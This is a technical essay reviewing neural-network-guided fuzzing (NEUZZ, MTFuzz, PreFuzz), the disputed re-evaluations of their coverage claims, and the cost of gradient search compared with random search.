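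## The case for a learned substitute: neural program smoothing and NEUZZ

Angora must rerun the program for every slope it estimates, and each slope concerns a single condition. NEUZZ instead takes its slopes from the network that She and colleagues train to predict edge coverage. One backward pass shows how the prediction for an edge would change with each input byte.

Dongdong She and colleagues treat fuzzing as an optimization problem. So few inputs trigger a bug that a function recording whether one does is too flat to maximize. The number of new edges an input reaches is easier to maximize, because many more inputs reach a new edge. AFL already favours such inputs, but it mutates and selects them without using the function's shape. In fields such as aerodynamics and machine learning, gradient methods do far better than mutation and selection on structured problems with many variables.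 She and colleagues expected a similar advantage in fuzzing if they could find a smooth approximation of the program.

### Smoothing a step

Smoothing a function means replacing its value at each point with an average over nearby points. For example, a program might take a branch when x > 10. The table compares the branch itself with its average over the eleven whole numbers from x − 5 to x + 5:

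| x | Branch taken? | Average over nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

At x = 8, the branch alone provides no direction for the search, but the average rises with x, which indicates that x should increase. At x = 4, the average is flat too, because no input within the window takes the branch.

*Smooth Interpretation* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2010) applied this idea to whole programs, using an average weighted by a bell curve (a Gaussian). The smoothed value at x is the program's expected output with Gaussian noise added to x. A step becomes an S-shaped curve, and the standard deviation of the noise, β, controls its steepness. For the condition x > 2, the smoothed value at x = 0 is 0.25 with β = 3, but only 0.00003 with β = 0.5.

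A large β gives the search a slope to follow from further away, but it also blurs the function, so the smoothed function's best point may be far from the true one. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama therefore start with a large β, search, reduce β, and search again from the point they found. Smoothing still has a limited reach. With β = 3, the crash at x == 7 becomes a bump about 0.13 high, but at x = 100 the smoothed value is around 10^−210.

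The average is hard to compute. A program has too many possible inputs to run it on all of them, and a random sample may miss the runs that matter most. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama note in *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (2011) that no algorithm can compute the average exactly for every program. They approximated it with a form of symbolic execution that tracks probability distributions through the code. They used this method to tune the settings of small control programs, including an automatic gear shift and a thermostat. Without smoothing, the same numerical search had failed on these programs.

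She and colleagues thought this kind of analysis would be far too slow for large programs. A neural network needs only examples of inputs and the edges they take, and it has gradients. However, it doesn't smooth the program in the sense defined above, because training doesn't make its output at x equal the average of the program's behaviour around x. Its output between the training examples depends on the pattern it has learned. The network could give a useful slope much further from a branch than averaging would, or a slope that has nothing to do with the program.

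### Training the network

NEUZZ gets its first training data from an ordinary fuzzer. Dongdong She and colleagues ran AFL for an hour on one processor core, which produced about 2,000 inputs per program on average. They left out files larger than 10 kilobytes, about a tenth of the total, and padded the shorter ones with zero bytes to the same length.

Each input comes with a list of the edges it takes, drawn from AFL's table of 65,536 entries. NEUZZ drops edges that no input has taken and merges edges that always occur together, because the data can't show which bytes affect one but not the other. This reduces the number of labels to about 4,000. If a later input takes only one of two merged edges, NEUZZ separates them the next time it prepares the data.

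The network has one input for each byte, a hidden layer of 4,096 units, and one output for each label. Each output is a number between 0 and 1 that predicts whether the program takes the corresponding edge. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these predictions and the edges actually taken. It takes less than two minutes on a graphics card, and accuracy on held-out inputs averages around 95%.

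With 10,000 input bytes and 4,000 labels, such a network has about 57 million weights, which NEUZZ trains on fewer than 2,000 examples. In a million trials on the PDF tool `mupdf`, a network with one hidden layer reached 260 new edges, while one with three hidden layers of the same width reached 82. She et al. suggest that the larger network was harder to train and overfitted the examples.

### From a gradient to a million inputs

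In each round, NEUZZ picks 100 of the network's outputs at random and two seeds for each. For each output and seed, it computes the gradient of the output with respect to the seed's bytes and mutates the bytes where the gradient is largest in absolute value.

Suppose the seed is the four bytes 100, 7, 250 and 32, in positions 0 to 3, and the slopes for the chosen edge are 0.02, 0.90, −0.40 and 0.01. The algorithm then works as follows:

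1. Take the two bytes with the largest slopes, ignoring signs. These are positions 1 and 2.
2. Move both in the direction of their signs by m, for every m from 1 to 255. Position 1 goes up and position 2 goes down. A byte that reaches 0 or 255 stays there.
3. Return to the seed and do the same in the opposite direction.
4. Double the number of bytes in the group and repeat.

Some of the inputs from the first group are:

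| m | With the signs | Against the signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 8, 249, 32 | 100, 6, 251, 32 |
| 2 | 100, 9, 248, 32 | 100, 5, 252, 32 |
| 7 | 100, 14, 243, 32 | 100, 0, 255, 32 |
| 193 | 100, 200, 57, 32 | 100, 0, 255, 32 |
| 255 | 100, 255, 0, 32 | 100, 0, 255, 32 |

NEUZZ takes its use of signs from FGSM, but FGSM takes one step of a fixed size, while NEUZZ tries every step size in both directions, so both bytes pass through all their possible values. If the signs of both slopes were wrong, the two columns would swap and NEUZZ would try the same inputs. If only one sign were wrong, the bytes would move up and down together and produce different pairs. The gradient is therefore mainly useful for choosing *where* to mutate. The first takeaway in the NEUZZ presentation slides is to use the network's gradients to identify the critical locations in an input.

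Choosing the right byte to change can save many trials. Suppose a branch requires the byte at position 1 to equal 200. The sweep reaches that value at m = 193. In a 10,000-byte file, a fuzzer that changes one random byte to a random value makes this change about once in 2.56 million trials. If the network ranks the byte first or second, NEUZZ makes the same change within 510 trials, although the change to the other byte might spoil the result.

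The sweep covers combinations much less thoroughly. The 510 trials in the example include only 257 of the 65,536 possible pairs of values for the two bytes. If the branch also required position 2 to equal 60, the sweep would miss it, because position 2 is at 57 when position 1 reaches 200.

NEUZZ repeats this for ten groups, the largest with about a thousand bytes, and makes 5,120 inputs from each seed. One gradient therefore guides ten times as many trials as in a step of GCG. With two seeds for each of the 100 outputs, a round has about a million trials. After each round, NEUZZ retrains the network on the inputs that reached new edges, together with a condensed set of older inputs so that it doesn't forget them.

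### How the search reaches unseen edges

The network has outputs only for edges that some input has already taken, so it can't provide a slope towards code that no input has reached, although Dongdong She and colleagues describe the 100 outputs as representing unexplored edges.

Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* (2022), explain how the method can still find new code. Suppose the program takes edge A when a certain byte is below 1 and edge B otherwise, and every input so far has taken A. A large slope for A at that byte suggests that the byte controls the condition. Changing the byte may make the program take B, which Wu and colleagues call A's sibling, even though the network was not trained on any input that takes B.

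The example that She and colleagues use to introduce NEUZZ is similar. A program computes 3^(a + b) and has a bug in a branch that runs only when the result is between 1 and 2, so a + b must be between 0 and about 0.63. AFL has reached the branches on either side of this range. The output of a network trained on those two branches changes gradually from one to the other, so following its slope can move a + b into the range between them.

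She and colleagues also tested a purely linear network, which ranks the bytes for a given edge in the same order whatever the seed. In a million trials on `readelf`, it reached 1,723 new edges, compared with 1,800 for the ordinary network. On `mupdf` it reached 93, compared with 260. The linear network probably fell further behind on `mupdf` because of the file format. The files that `readelf` examines begin with a header whose fields have fixed positions, so the same bytes matter across files, whereas the important parts of a PDF can be almost anywhere.

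### The original results

She and colleagues compared NEUZZ with five other fuzzers on ten real programs, which averaged 47,546 lines of code. Every fuzzer started from the same inputs, produced by an hour of AFL, and ran for 24 hours. The second column of the table gives the edges AFL covered in that first hour, and the others give the edges that each fuzzer then added:

| Program | First hour | Added by NEUZZ | Added by AFL |
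|---|---|---|---|
| `readelf` | 4,490 | 4,942 | 746 |
| `nm` | 3,779 | 2,056 | 1,418 |
| `objdump` | 5,196 | 2,318 | 257 |
| `size` | 2,578 | 2,262 | 1,236 |
| `strip` | 5,789 | 3,177 | 856 |
| `libjpeg` | 3,117 | 1,022 | 94 |
| `libxml` | 6,691 | 1,596 | 517 |
| `mupdf` | 4,624 | 487 | 370 |
| `zlib` | 1,479 | 376 | 374 |
| `harfbuzz` | 8,279 | 6,081 | 3,255 |

NEUZZ added the most edges on all ten programs. Its total of 24,317 is 2.7 times AFL's 9,123, close to the headline claim of three times the coverage of the other fuzzers, but the ratio is this high only because it leaves out the first hour. With that hour included, NEUZZ covered about 28% more edges than AFL, assuming that She and colleagues counted both sets of edges in the same way. Counting only the added edges is a fair way to measure progress on edges that are hard for AFL to reach, but the 28% figure is a better measure of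 how much more of the program NEUZZ covers.

NEUZZ also found 60 bugs, while the next best fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, found 29 and 27. She et al. report that 31 of the 60 were previously unknown and that the other fuzzers missed them. Many of the bugs came from the sweep through extreme values. NEUZZ crashed `readelf` by setting the number of sections in a file to zero, and made `libjpeg` run out of memory by giving it a sampling factor far above the permitted maximum of 4. In both cases, the gradient only had to identify the right byte, because the sweep tries the extreme values for every selected byte.

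In a separate test, NEUZZ and AFL each made a million trials on four programs. NEUZZ reached between 3 and 13 times as many new edges as AFL. This is good evidence that its mutations were better chosen, although the comparison leaves out the time NEUZZ spent on training.

### LAVA-M and the help from instrumentation

NEUZZ also found every listed artificial bug in three of the four LAVA-M programs and 1,582 in the fourth, `who`, slightly more than Angora's 1,541. A network trained on whole comparisons would have had little chance of finding these magic-number bugs, because hardly any training input would satisfy such a comparison.

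She and colleagues therefore instrumented the comparisons much as Steelix does. After running AFL for an hour, they trained the network and used its gradient to look for the byte that affected the first of the four comparisons. They then searched the neighbouring bytes exhaustively, one at a time, which kept the total to 1,024 trials per bug.

The instrumentation made partial matches visible, the gradient supplied only the position, and the exhaustive search found the values. Knowing the position is still useful, and it was apparently enough for `md5sum`, where copying can fail because the program processes the input first. But the result is weak evidence for following slopes, because Steelix and AFL++ find positions without a neural network. REDQUEEN also found many more of the bugs in `who`.

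NEUZZ used the same instrumentation on 50 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, running for six hours on each. It found bugs in 31 of them, compared with 25 for Driller and 21 for AFL. Some of this advantage may also come from the instrumentation.

### MTFuzz: more to learn from each input

Largely the same team soon changed the design. She, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *MTFuzz*, argued that an hour of fuzzing gives a network too little to learn from. Only a few bytes in a file affect which branches the program takes, and the saved inputs contain few examples of changes to them. MTFuzz tries to learn more from the same inputs by training one network on three tasks:

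- **Edge coverage**, as in NEUZZ.
- **How close the input came to an edge.** An edge scores 1 if the program took it, 0.5 if the program took an edge leading directly to it, and 0 otherwise. This is a coarse relative of branch distance. It shows that the program reached a condition, but not how nearly the condition held.
- **The calls that led to an edge.** The network predicts each edge together with the chain of function calls through which the program reached it.

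The third task is useful when calling a function is safe in one place and dangerous in another. In an example from She and colleagues, a program calls the same function twice, with a different input value each time. If the value is positive, the function copies text whose length depends on that value. With the inputs 1 and 0, the first call copies five characters into an eight-character space. With 0 and 8, the second call copies twelve and overflows it. Both inputs take the same edges inside the function, so ordinary edge coverage can't distinguish them, but the record of calls can.

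All three tasks share the network's first layers, which compress the input into 512 numbers. MTFuzz scores each byte by summing the absolute slopes of all 512 numbers with respect to that byte, rather than choosing an edge as NEUZZ does. It then tries every value from 0 to 255 at the 1,024 highest-scoring positions. Absolute slopes have no sign, so MTFuzz explicitly uses the gradient only to choose where to mutate and a sweep to find the value, as NEUZZ already largely did.

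MTFuzz also changes how the network learns about rare edges. If only 10 of 2,000 inputs take an edge, a network that always predicts "not taken" is right 99.5% of the time without learning which bytes matter. NEUZZ's 95% accuracy may hide failures of this kind. MTFuzz therefore multiplies the penalty for missing an edge by the ratio of inputs that don't take it to inputs that do, which is 199 in this example. When MTFuzz chooses inputs for retraining, it also includes some that reach the rarest edges.

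Two further additions work without gradients. One copies the value a comparison requires into the input. She et al. credit it with MTFuzz's better result on LAVA-M, where MTFuzz found 1,833 bugs in `who`. The other, called Crack, changes the input one byte at a time and checks whether the variables in an unexplored condition change. If they do, it tries each possible value of that byte.

On the ten programs from the NEUZZ experiment, with five 24-hour runs each, MTFuzz reached an average of 1,277 more new edges than NEUZZ. It found 71 bugs, compared with NEUZZ's 60. Because MTFuzz made all these changes at once, these results don't show how much of the gain came from a better gradient.

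### PreFuzz: fewer wasted edges and more randomness

PreFuzz, which Wu and colleagues built on NEUZZ, addresses two other weaknesses. The first is that NEUZZ chooses edges at random, so it often spends thousands of trials trying to get from edge A to its sibling B when other inputs have already covered B. PreFuzz concentrates on edges that may still lead to unexplored ones. This cut the number of edges to consider in each round by 24%, from an average of 1,230 to 935.

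The second weakness is the sweep itself, which always mutates the highest-ranked bytes in the same systematic way. Wu and colleagues measured how quickly different methods found new edges:

| Method | New edges per second |
|---|---|
| AFL's systematic stage | 0.10 |
| NEUZZ | 0.26 |
| AFL's havoc stage | 2.26 |
| PreFuzz's random stage | 3.66 |

Havoc found new edges almost nine times as fast as NEUZZ. AFL's overall rate was only 0.24 because its systematic stage was slow, which may help explain why NEUZZ beat AFL so easily in the original experiments.

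PreFuzz therefore adds a stage that picks bytes at random, guided by the gradients. This stage was 62% faster than havoc, although some of the speedup may come from better seeds, since it also mutates inputs that PreFuzz's gradient stage found.

NEUZZ covered an average of 22,395 new edges across 28 programs, though edges were counted differently in the original experiments. Adding the random stage alone raised the average to 28,636. PreFuzz, which also chooses edges more carefully, reached 32,042, so about two thirds of its improvement over NEUZZ came from restoring random mutation.

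## Does neural program smoothing outperform ordinary fuzzers?

Half of the ten programs in the original NEUZZ experiment come from GNU Binutils and read the same type of file, so the results could reflect how well the method suits that format. Before building PreFuzz, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison between NEUZZ and AFL on a larger and more varied set of programs.

### A larger benchmark

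They kept nine of the original programs (they couldn't get `zlib` to run) and added 19, chosen from the programs that fuzzing papers at eight major conferences used most often in 2020. The 28 programs cover 12 input formats. They kept the original procedure of 24-hour runs after an hour of AFL, with five runs for each fuzzer.

NEUZZ found an average of 22,395 new edges per program and AFL found 20,265. That is a lead of 10.5%, where the original experiment had NEUZZ finding 2.7 times as many. The results also varied a great deal, from 31.2% fewer edges than AFL on `jhead` to 180.5% more on `readelf`. Splitting the programs by where they came from explains much of the difference:

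| Programs | AFL | NEUZZ | NEUZZ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the original experiment | 15,621 | 26,081 | +67% |
| Nineteen new ones | 22,466 | 20,649 | −8% |

NEUZZ still beat AFL on all nine of the original programs, but on only 10 of the 19 new ones. The style-sheet compiler `libsass` alone accounts for the deficit in the second row, and without it the two fuzzers were almost level. The direction of the original result therefore held on the programs that She and colleagues had used, but the result did not carry over to others.

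The size of the lead also depends on how one counts edges. Wu and colleagues used `afl-showmap`, a tool that comes with AFL, while the NEUZZ team had counted entries in AFL's coverage table. For the same runs, NEUZZ's lead is 10.5% with `afl-showmap` and 35.3% with the original method. The original method can also hide differences. On `base64`, it counts no new edges for NEUZZ, while `afl-showmap` counts 1,202, close to AFL's 1,344.

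Wu and colleagues found that NEUZZ did relatively better on larger programs. They think this is because a small program soon has few unexplored siblings left, so NEUZZ wastes more of its trials. File format may also matter. NEUZZ found 87% more edges than AFL on the five Binutils programs, which are fairly large, but only 22% more on `mupdf`, the largest program in the set.

### How much the gradient contributed

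To test whether the gradients identify useful bytes, Wu and colleagues reversed the ranking so that NEUZZ concentrated on the bytes with the smallest gradients. If NEUZZ works because of the gradients, this should make it perform much worse.

Reversing the byte ranking lowered NEUZZ's average coverage from 22,395 edges to 20,724. NEUZZ found 8.1% more edges with the normal ranking, so the ranking does contain information. But the reversed version still did slightly better than AFL. On the nine original programs, it averaged 23,597 edges, 51% more than AFL, so it kept about three quarters of NEUZZ's lead there. The reversed version beat the normal one on `mupdf` and four other programs.

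Most of that lead must come from something other than the gradient. One candidate is the sweep through all values of a byte, which tries extreme values whichever byte is chosen. Another is AFL's slow systematic stage. Sweeping randomly chosen bytes would be a better control than reversing the ranking, because a reversed ranking starts with the least promising bytes and so probably exaggerates what the gradient adds.

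The design of the network mattered even less. Wu and colleagues replaced NEUZZ's simple network with a convolutional one and with two recurrent ones, which process the input as a sequence. Average coverage rose by 1.2% to 3.3%. MTFuzz, which trains its network on three tasks, averaged 22,070 edges, slightly fewer than NEUZZ. Without its gradient-free component, Crack, it averaged 20,648.

Wu and colleagues thought this made sense because NEUZZ only needs slopes that connect bytes to known edges, and a simple model may be enough to provide them. It doesn't need a network that predicts well on new inputs. Under the heading "Edge selection? Yes! Gradient computation? Maybe.", they then asked whether providing these slopes requires a neural network at all.

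### The 2023 re-evaluation

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) were much more negative. They compared six fuzzers on 23 programs, running each combination 30 times for 24 hours, which took over 11 years of processor time. Three were ordinary fuzzers: AFL, AFL++ and HavocMAB, which learns during a run which random mutations work best. The others were NEUZZ, PreFuzz and Neuzz++, a new version of NEUZZ that they wrote as an add-on to AFL++. These three also used 5.5 years of graphics card time, which the ordinary fuzzers didn't need.

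AFL covered more edges than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. AFL++ had the highest average on 11 programs, HavocMAB on eight, and AFL and Neuzz++ on two each. NEUZZ and PreFuzz did not come first on any. The table shows the average number of edges on nine of the programs:

| Program | AFL | NEUZZ | AFL++ | Neuzz++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `freetype2` | 10,722 | 8,569 | 11,090 | 10,960 |
| `harfbuzz` | 12,056 | 10,672 | 11,887 | 11,654 |
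| `libjpeg` | 2,685 | 2,647 | 3,058 | 2,892 |
| `libpng` | 1,234 | 1,220 | 1,235 | 1,241 |
| `libxml2` | 4,857 | 4,895 | 9,155 | 7,306 |
| `openh264` | 13,381 | 14,135 | 15,234 | 15,126 |
| `proj4` | 1,837 | 1,526 | 5,585 | 4,550 |
| `woff2` | 3,305 | 2,080 | 3,472 | 3,062 |
| `zlib` | 615 | 592 | 623 | 620 |

NEUZZ beat AFL on three programs, but only its win on `openh264` is clear. It led by 38 edges on `libxml2` and by 21 on `libarchive`, while results typically varied by several hundred edges from run to run.

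`harfbuzz`, `libjpeg`, `libxml2` and `zlib` were also in the original experiment, where NEUZZ beat AFL on every program. Wu and colleagues found NEUZZ well ahead on three of the four, with almost twice as many new edges as AFL on `libjpeg`. So two outside teams got conflicting results for NEUZZ and AFL on some of the same software, although their versions and setups may differ. Nicolae and colleagues attribute the better results in earlier papers to outdated or incorrect experimental practices.

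Neuzz++ is a more informative test than NEUZZ because it is essentially AFL++ with a neural network added. If the gradient-guided mutations were better than the ones AFL++ would otherwise have made, Neuzz++ should cover more edges than AFL++. It covered fewer on 19 of the 23 programs and led by 2 to 14 edges on the other four. Neuzz++ beat NEUZZ on 22 programs, but its largest gains, as on `proj4`, came where AFL++ also did far better than AFL, so most of the improvement probably came from AFL++.

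Nicolae and colleagues also measured how much the learned part of each fuzzer contributed. On five of the programs, NEUZZ's network accounted for between 0 and 635 edges on average, out of totals between 2,863 and 12,518. They explain the small contribution by what the network learns and what it can be used to target.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

For `libpng`, Nicolae and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.86 and a precision of 0.28 for the network's predictions of edge coverage. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, and precision is the share of predictions that an edge will be taken that are right.

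These two numbers fit together easily when most edges are rare. Take 100 inputs and ten edges, which make 1,000 labels, and suppose that 96 of the labels are "taken":

| | Network predicts "taken" | Network predicts "not taken" |
|---|---|---|
| Really taken | 28 | 68 |
| Really not taken | 72 | 832 |

The network is right 28 + 832 = 860 times, so its accuracy is 0.86. It predicts "taken" 100 times and is right on 28 of them, so its precision is 0.28. But a rule that always answers "not taken" would be right 904 times.

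The same thing happens whenever precision is below one half. Most of the "taken" predictions are then wrong, so changing them all to "not taken" fixes more errors than it causes. If the two `libpng` figures cover the same set of labels, that network was less accurate than always predicting "not taken".

NEUZZ makes the imbalance worse by merging edges, because the edges that every input takes all become one label, while many rare edges keep their own labels. For `libpng`, merging reduced about 900 edges to 293.

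She and colleagues reported 95% accuracy, but always answering "not taken" would score just as well if a typical input took only one in twenty of the labelled edges. The result would be impressive if a typical input took half of them.

Nicolae and colleagues plotted the network's predictions for `libpng` and found that they were almost the same for every input. The network had learned which edges are common, but not which inputs take the rare ones. Nicolae and colleagues attribute this to having few training examples relative to the size of the inputs and the number of edges, and to the imbalance between common and rare edges.

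Poor predictions make it less likely that NEUZZ can usefully rank which bytes to mutate, but they don't rule it out. A prediction that never changed would have no slope and so couldn't guide mutation, but these predictions did change a little, and NEUZZ only needs to rank the bytes. The reversal experiment suggests that its rankings were often somewhat useful on other programs.

### Edges the network has never seen

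The other explanation is that the network has outputs only for edges that some input has already reached. Nicolae and colleagues call this a fundamental flaw.

Wu and colleagues' partial answer, that changing the right byte can lead to a known edge's unexplored sibling, works less often than it seems to. Take the following code:

```
if (b[0] == 80)
  if (b[5] < 200) A();
  else B();
```

Suppose that NEUZZ has four training inputs and none of them reaches B:

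| b[0] | b[5] | Passes the first check | Takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | yes | yes |
| 80 | 150 | yes | yes |
| 33 | 90 | no | no |
| 7 | 240 | no | no |

The last two columns are identical because, while B is unexplored, every input that passes the first check goes on to A. NEUZZ therefore merges the two edges into one label. The network may learn that b[0] matters for this label, but the data doesn't show that b[5] determines whether an input reaches A or B. To reach B, the search has to keep b[0] at 80 and raise b[5], but the gradient is likely to point to b[0] as the byte to change.

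The gradient is more useful when known branches lie on both sides of an unknown one. Suppose the program takes A when b[5] is below 200, B from 200 to 230, and a third branch, C, above 230. If some inputs have reached A and others C, their labels differ, and the network can learn that b[5] matters. A sweep over b[5] will then pass through B. She and colleagues introduced NEUZZ with an example of this kind.

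The missing-edge argument therefore shows that NEUZZ cannot aim at new code, but NEUZZ may still reach some. The network can help fill gaps between known branches. NEUZZ may also reach new code by chance, since b[5] may affect some other known edge or be in one of the larger groups of bytes that NEUZZ sweeps.

Nicolae and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment on `libpng`. They targeted every known edge in turn, generated a few thousand mutations for each, and found no new edges. However, they used the network to estimate which edges the mutated inputs would reach instead of running the program on them. Since the network has outputs only for known edges, this test could not have shown a new one. Their real fuzzing runs, in which the learned part contributed little, are better evidence.

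### The reply from the NEUZZ team

She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, replied that the main conclusion of the 2023 paper was "entirely wrong". They listed four faults in how Nicolae and colleagues had run NEUZZ:

- The modified version of NEUZZ did not initialize correctly in persistent mode.
- A bug caused a crash.
- The training data mixed inputs that came from different seeds.
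- The final count left out some of the inputs that NEUZZ had generated.

All of these would tend to lower NEUZZ's score. After correcting them, She and colleagues compared NEUZZ with AFL on four programs, with five runs for each, and found NEUZZ ahead. On `freetype`, for example, NEUZZ covered 8,267 edges, 34% more than AFL's 6,157.

That result looks odd next to the 2023 figures for the same library, where NEUZZ covered 8,569 edges and AFL 10,722. After the corrections, NEUZZ's coverage is slightly lower than in those figures, and it beats AFL only because AFL's coverage is 43% lower. The numbers are not directly comparable, since the two teams may have counted edges differently and different starting seeds could easily have reduced AFL's coverage. Still, they don't show that fixing the faults increased NEUZZ's coverage.

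Mixed seeds probably do hurt NEUZZ, as She and colleagues argue. Its network has one input for each byte position. If all the training files descend from one seed, byte 40 probably has a similar role in most of them. If they descend from several seeds with different layouts, byte 40 might be part of the image width in one file and part of a comment in another, and the network has to learn from contradictory examples. But testers often have many sample files, and an ordinary fuzzer can use them all, so a fuzzer that works well only when its inputs descend from a single seed is useful in fewer situations.

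### What survives

If the reply is right about the faults, the 2023 figures for NEUZZ are unreliable. The figures for PreFuzz may be too, since Wu and colleagues built it from NEUZZ's code.

At least part of the criticism doesn't apply to some of the 2023 evidence. Nicolae and colleagues also ran four programs without persistent mode, so the initialization fault can't have affected those runs, although the other three faults could have. Seven of the 23 programs had only one seed, so mixed seeds can't explain why AFL beat NEUZZ on six of them, though the other faults might. Mixed seeds also can't explain the poor network for `libpng`, which was one of the seven.

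Neuzz++ is the most important case. It is a separate implementation, and the faults that She and colleagues identify appear to be in the modified NEUZZ code. The training data for Neuzz++ may still have mixed seeds on the other 16 programs. Otherwise, the finding that adding the network to AFL++ usually reduced coverage seems to stand.

The reply compares NEUZZ only with AFL, so it gives no reason to think NEUZZ would beat AFL++. It also doesn't address the missing-edge argument, which concerns the method's design and would apply even to a flawless implementation.

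The alleged faults do not affect the experiments by Wu and colleagues, which were done earlier with a separate setup. NEUZZ led AFL by 10.5% in those experiments, which is probably the best available estimate of how the two compare on a broad set of programs. NEUZZ can do much better than that on Binutils. But AFL++ now skips the slow systematic stage that held AFL back in those experiments, so even a real lead over AFL is weak evidence of how NEUZZ compares with current fuzzers. On present evidence, neural program smoothing does not outperform them.

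As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an answer to the reply or independently rerun the disputed experiments. Readers who learn about the subject from a survey may not find out about the dispute. For example, the passage on NEUZZ in Wienczkowski's April 2026 survey of security testing repeats the tool's gains over AFL without mentioning that they have been challenged.

### Testing the next learned fuzzer

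A new learned fuzzer needs a stronger baseline than AFL. Researchers who just need a good fuzzer tend to choose AFL++, as in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), which used it to test command-line utilities. The most useful comparison is between AFL++ with and without the learned part, because any difference comes from the learning. A third version that replaces the network's choices with random bytes would show whether the gradient itself helps.

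Five runs may be too few, because a comparison can easily favour the wrong fuzzer when results vary widely between runs. In the 2023 experiment, AFL averaged 1,837 edges on `proj4`, with a standard deviation of 1,621 between runs. The standard error of that average is about 725 edges with five runs and still about 296 with 30.

All the main experiments in this dispute stopped after 24 hours, but some of the AFL++ runs in the 2026 study of utilities were still finding new paths after days. A learned fuzzer might do better in a longer run, because it would collect more training data, or it might lose its lead once the easier edges run out. A fair test should account for run length and also for the graphics card, perhaps by giving the ordinary fuzzer extra processor cores that cost as much as the card.

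Researchers should test the effect of seeds separately, with one set of runs starting from a single file and another from a varied collection. This would show how much a result depends on varied seeds, which the NEUZZ team now considers necessary. If researchers report the network's accuracy at predicting coverage, they should also report its precision on rare edges and the score of a constant prediction.

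Some of the disagreement over NEUZZ might have been avoided if its developers had checked the modified code before the experiments, which took 11 years of processor time. A short trial on one of the original programs could have served the same purpose. If a modified fuzzer can't roughly reproduce its published result on `readelf`, researchers have reason to look for a fault before testing it on other programs.

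## Do gradients beat random search at equal cost?

NEUZZ takes its gradients from a network that approximates a program, so a poor approximation could explain its weak results. A language model's own gradients are exact at the current input, so if a search that uses them does no better than one that picks changes at random, inaccurate gradients can't be the reason. A fair comparison must give both searches the same amount of computation, so it matters how much computation a gradient takes.

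### The price of a gradient

A searcher without access to the model's weights can estimate slopes by finite differences, as Angora does. For n values, this takes n + 1 trials, one on the current input and one with each value changed slightly (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, 2026, a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work).

A searcher with the weights can use backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and gets every slope in one pass. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the cost as typically two or three times that of computing the function itself, and always less than six times. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, gives a lower ceiling of four. Neither limit depends on n:

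| What the searcher can change | Values | Finite differences | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two integers in a program's condition | 2 | 3 trials | Usually unavailable |
| A 20-token suffix, with 4,096 numbers per embedding | 81,920 | 81,921 trials | About 2 to 3 trials' worth |
| A 224-by-224 colour image | 150,528 | 150,529 trials | About 2 to 3 trials' worth |

Finite differences suit Angora because its byte tracking often leaves only a few values to change. For a network, they would use up most budgets before the search took its first step.

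The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a backward pass during training usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Roughly half of that goes into gradients for the weights, which a search that changes only the input can skip. But the backward pass needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

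With its original settings, GCG tests 512 swaps for every gradient it computes. Each gradient takes about as much computation as testing three more swaps, so it adds less than 1% to a step. A random search using the same amount of computation could test 515 swaps instead of 512, which would hardly help.

The gradient's share of the running time can be much larger in practice. When Ciosek and colleagues replaced the backward pass in GCG with a prediction, they could process 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second. The exact gradient must therefore have taken at least a third of the running time in their setup, perhaps because they tested fewer swaps per step. A comparison that counts only trials would have left out that time.

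### How many steps a gradient saves

Nesterov analysed a method that needs no gradient and only two trials per step, however many inputs there are. The searcher picks a random direction u, moves the input a tiny distance μ along it, and measures how much the function changes. The next input is then:

x − h · [(f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ] · u

The part in square brackets is the estimated slope along u, and h sets the size of the step. If the function rises along u, the searcher moves the other way.

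The earlier function f(x, y) = x² + 3y has value 7 and gradient (4, 3) at x = 2, y = 1. With the random direction (1, −1), μ = 0.1 and h = 0.1, the test point is (2.1, 0.9), where f is 7.11, so the estimated slope is 1.1. The step leads to (1.89, 1.11), where f is about 6.90. A gradient step with the same h leads to (1.6, 0.7), where f is 4.66. The random step lowers f much less because its direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

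With many inputs, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. If the steepest slope is s, the slope along a direction at angle θ to the gradient is s · cos θ. The progress from a step of well-chosen length is proportional to the square of the slope, and cos² θ averages 1/n over all directions in n dimensions. On average, a random step therefore makes about 1/n of the progress of a gradient step.

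Nesterov proved a bound that matches this reasoning, and the published version (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) kept it. On smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with gradually changing slopes, the random method takes at most about n times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. If gradient descent needed 100 steps on a colour image of the usual size, using as much compute as about 300 trials, the random method might need 15 million steps and 30 million trials.

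This bound is a worst case, and a function that depends mainly on a few of its inputs may be much easier. A network's loss also isn't convex, so the bound is only a rough guide even for images. It hardly applies to tokens, because both methods need to change the input by small amounts, which isn't possible when swapping tokens.

According to Nesterov, gradient-free methods went almost entirely out of use for several decades after researchers showed, in the early 1980s, how to compute gradients automatically. One reason the methods later came back was that some old software returns only function values and would be too expensive to rewrite.

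### When better trials take too long

Bounds of this kind count steps and ignore how long each one takes, as Gasnikov and colleagues point out. A searcher with a deadline has to consider both. Suppose a random search runs 2,000 trials per second and one trial in a million succeeds, so that the first success takes 500 seconds on average. A guided method makes each trial ten times as likely to succeed:

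| Guided trials per second | Average time to first success |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds |
| 200 | 500 seconds |
| 50 | 2,000 seconds |

The guided method matches random search at 200 trials per second, a tenth of the random speed. As Zalewski argued about fuzzers, guidance helps only if it improves the odds of each trial by a larger factor than it slows the trials down. Likewise, predicted gradients outperformed exact ones in the FGSM experiments because their speed more than made up for their lower success rate.

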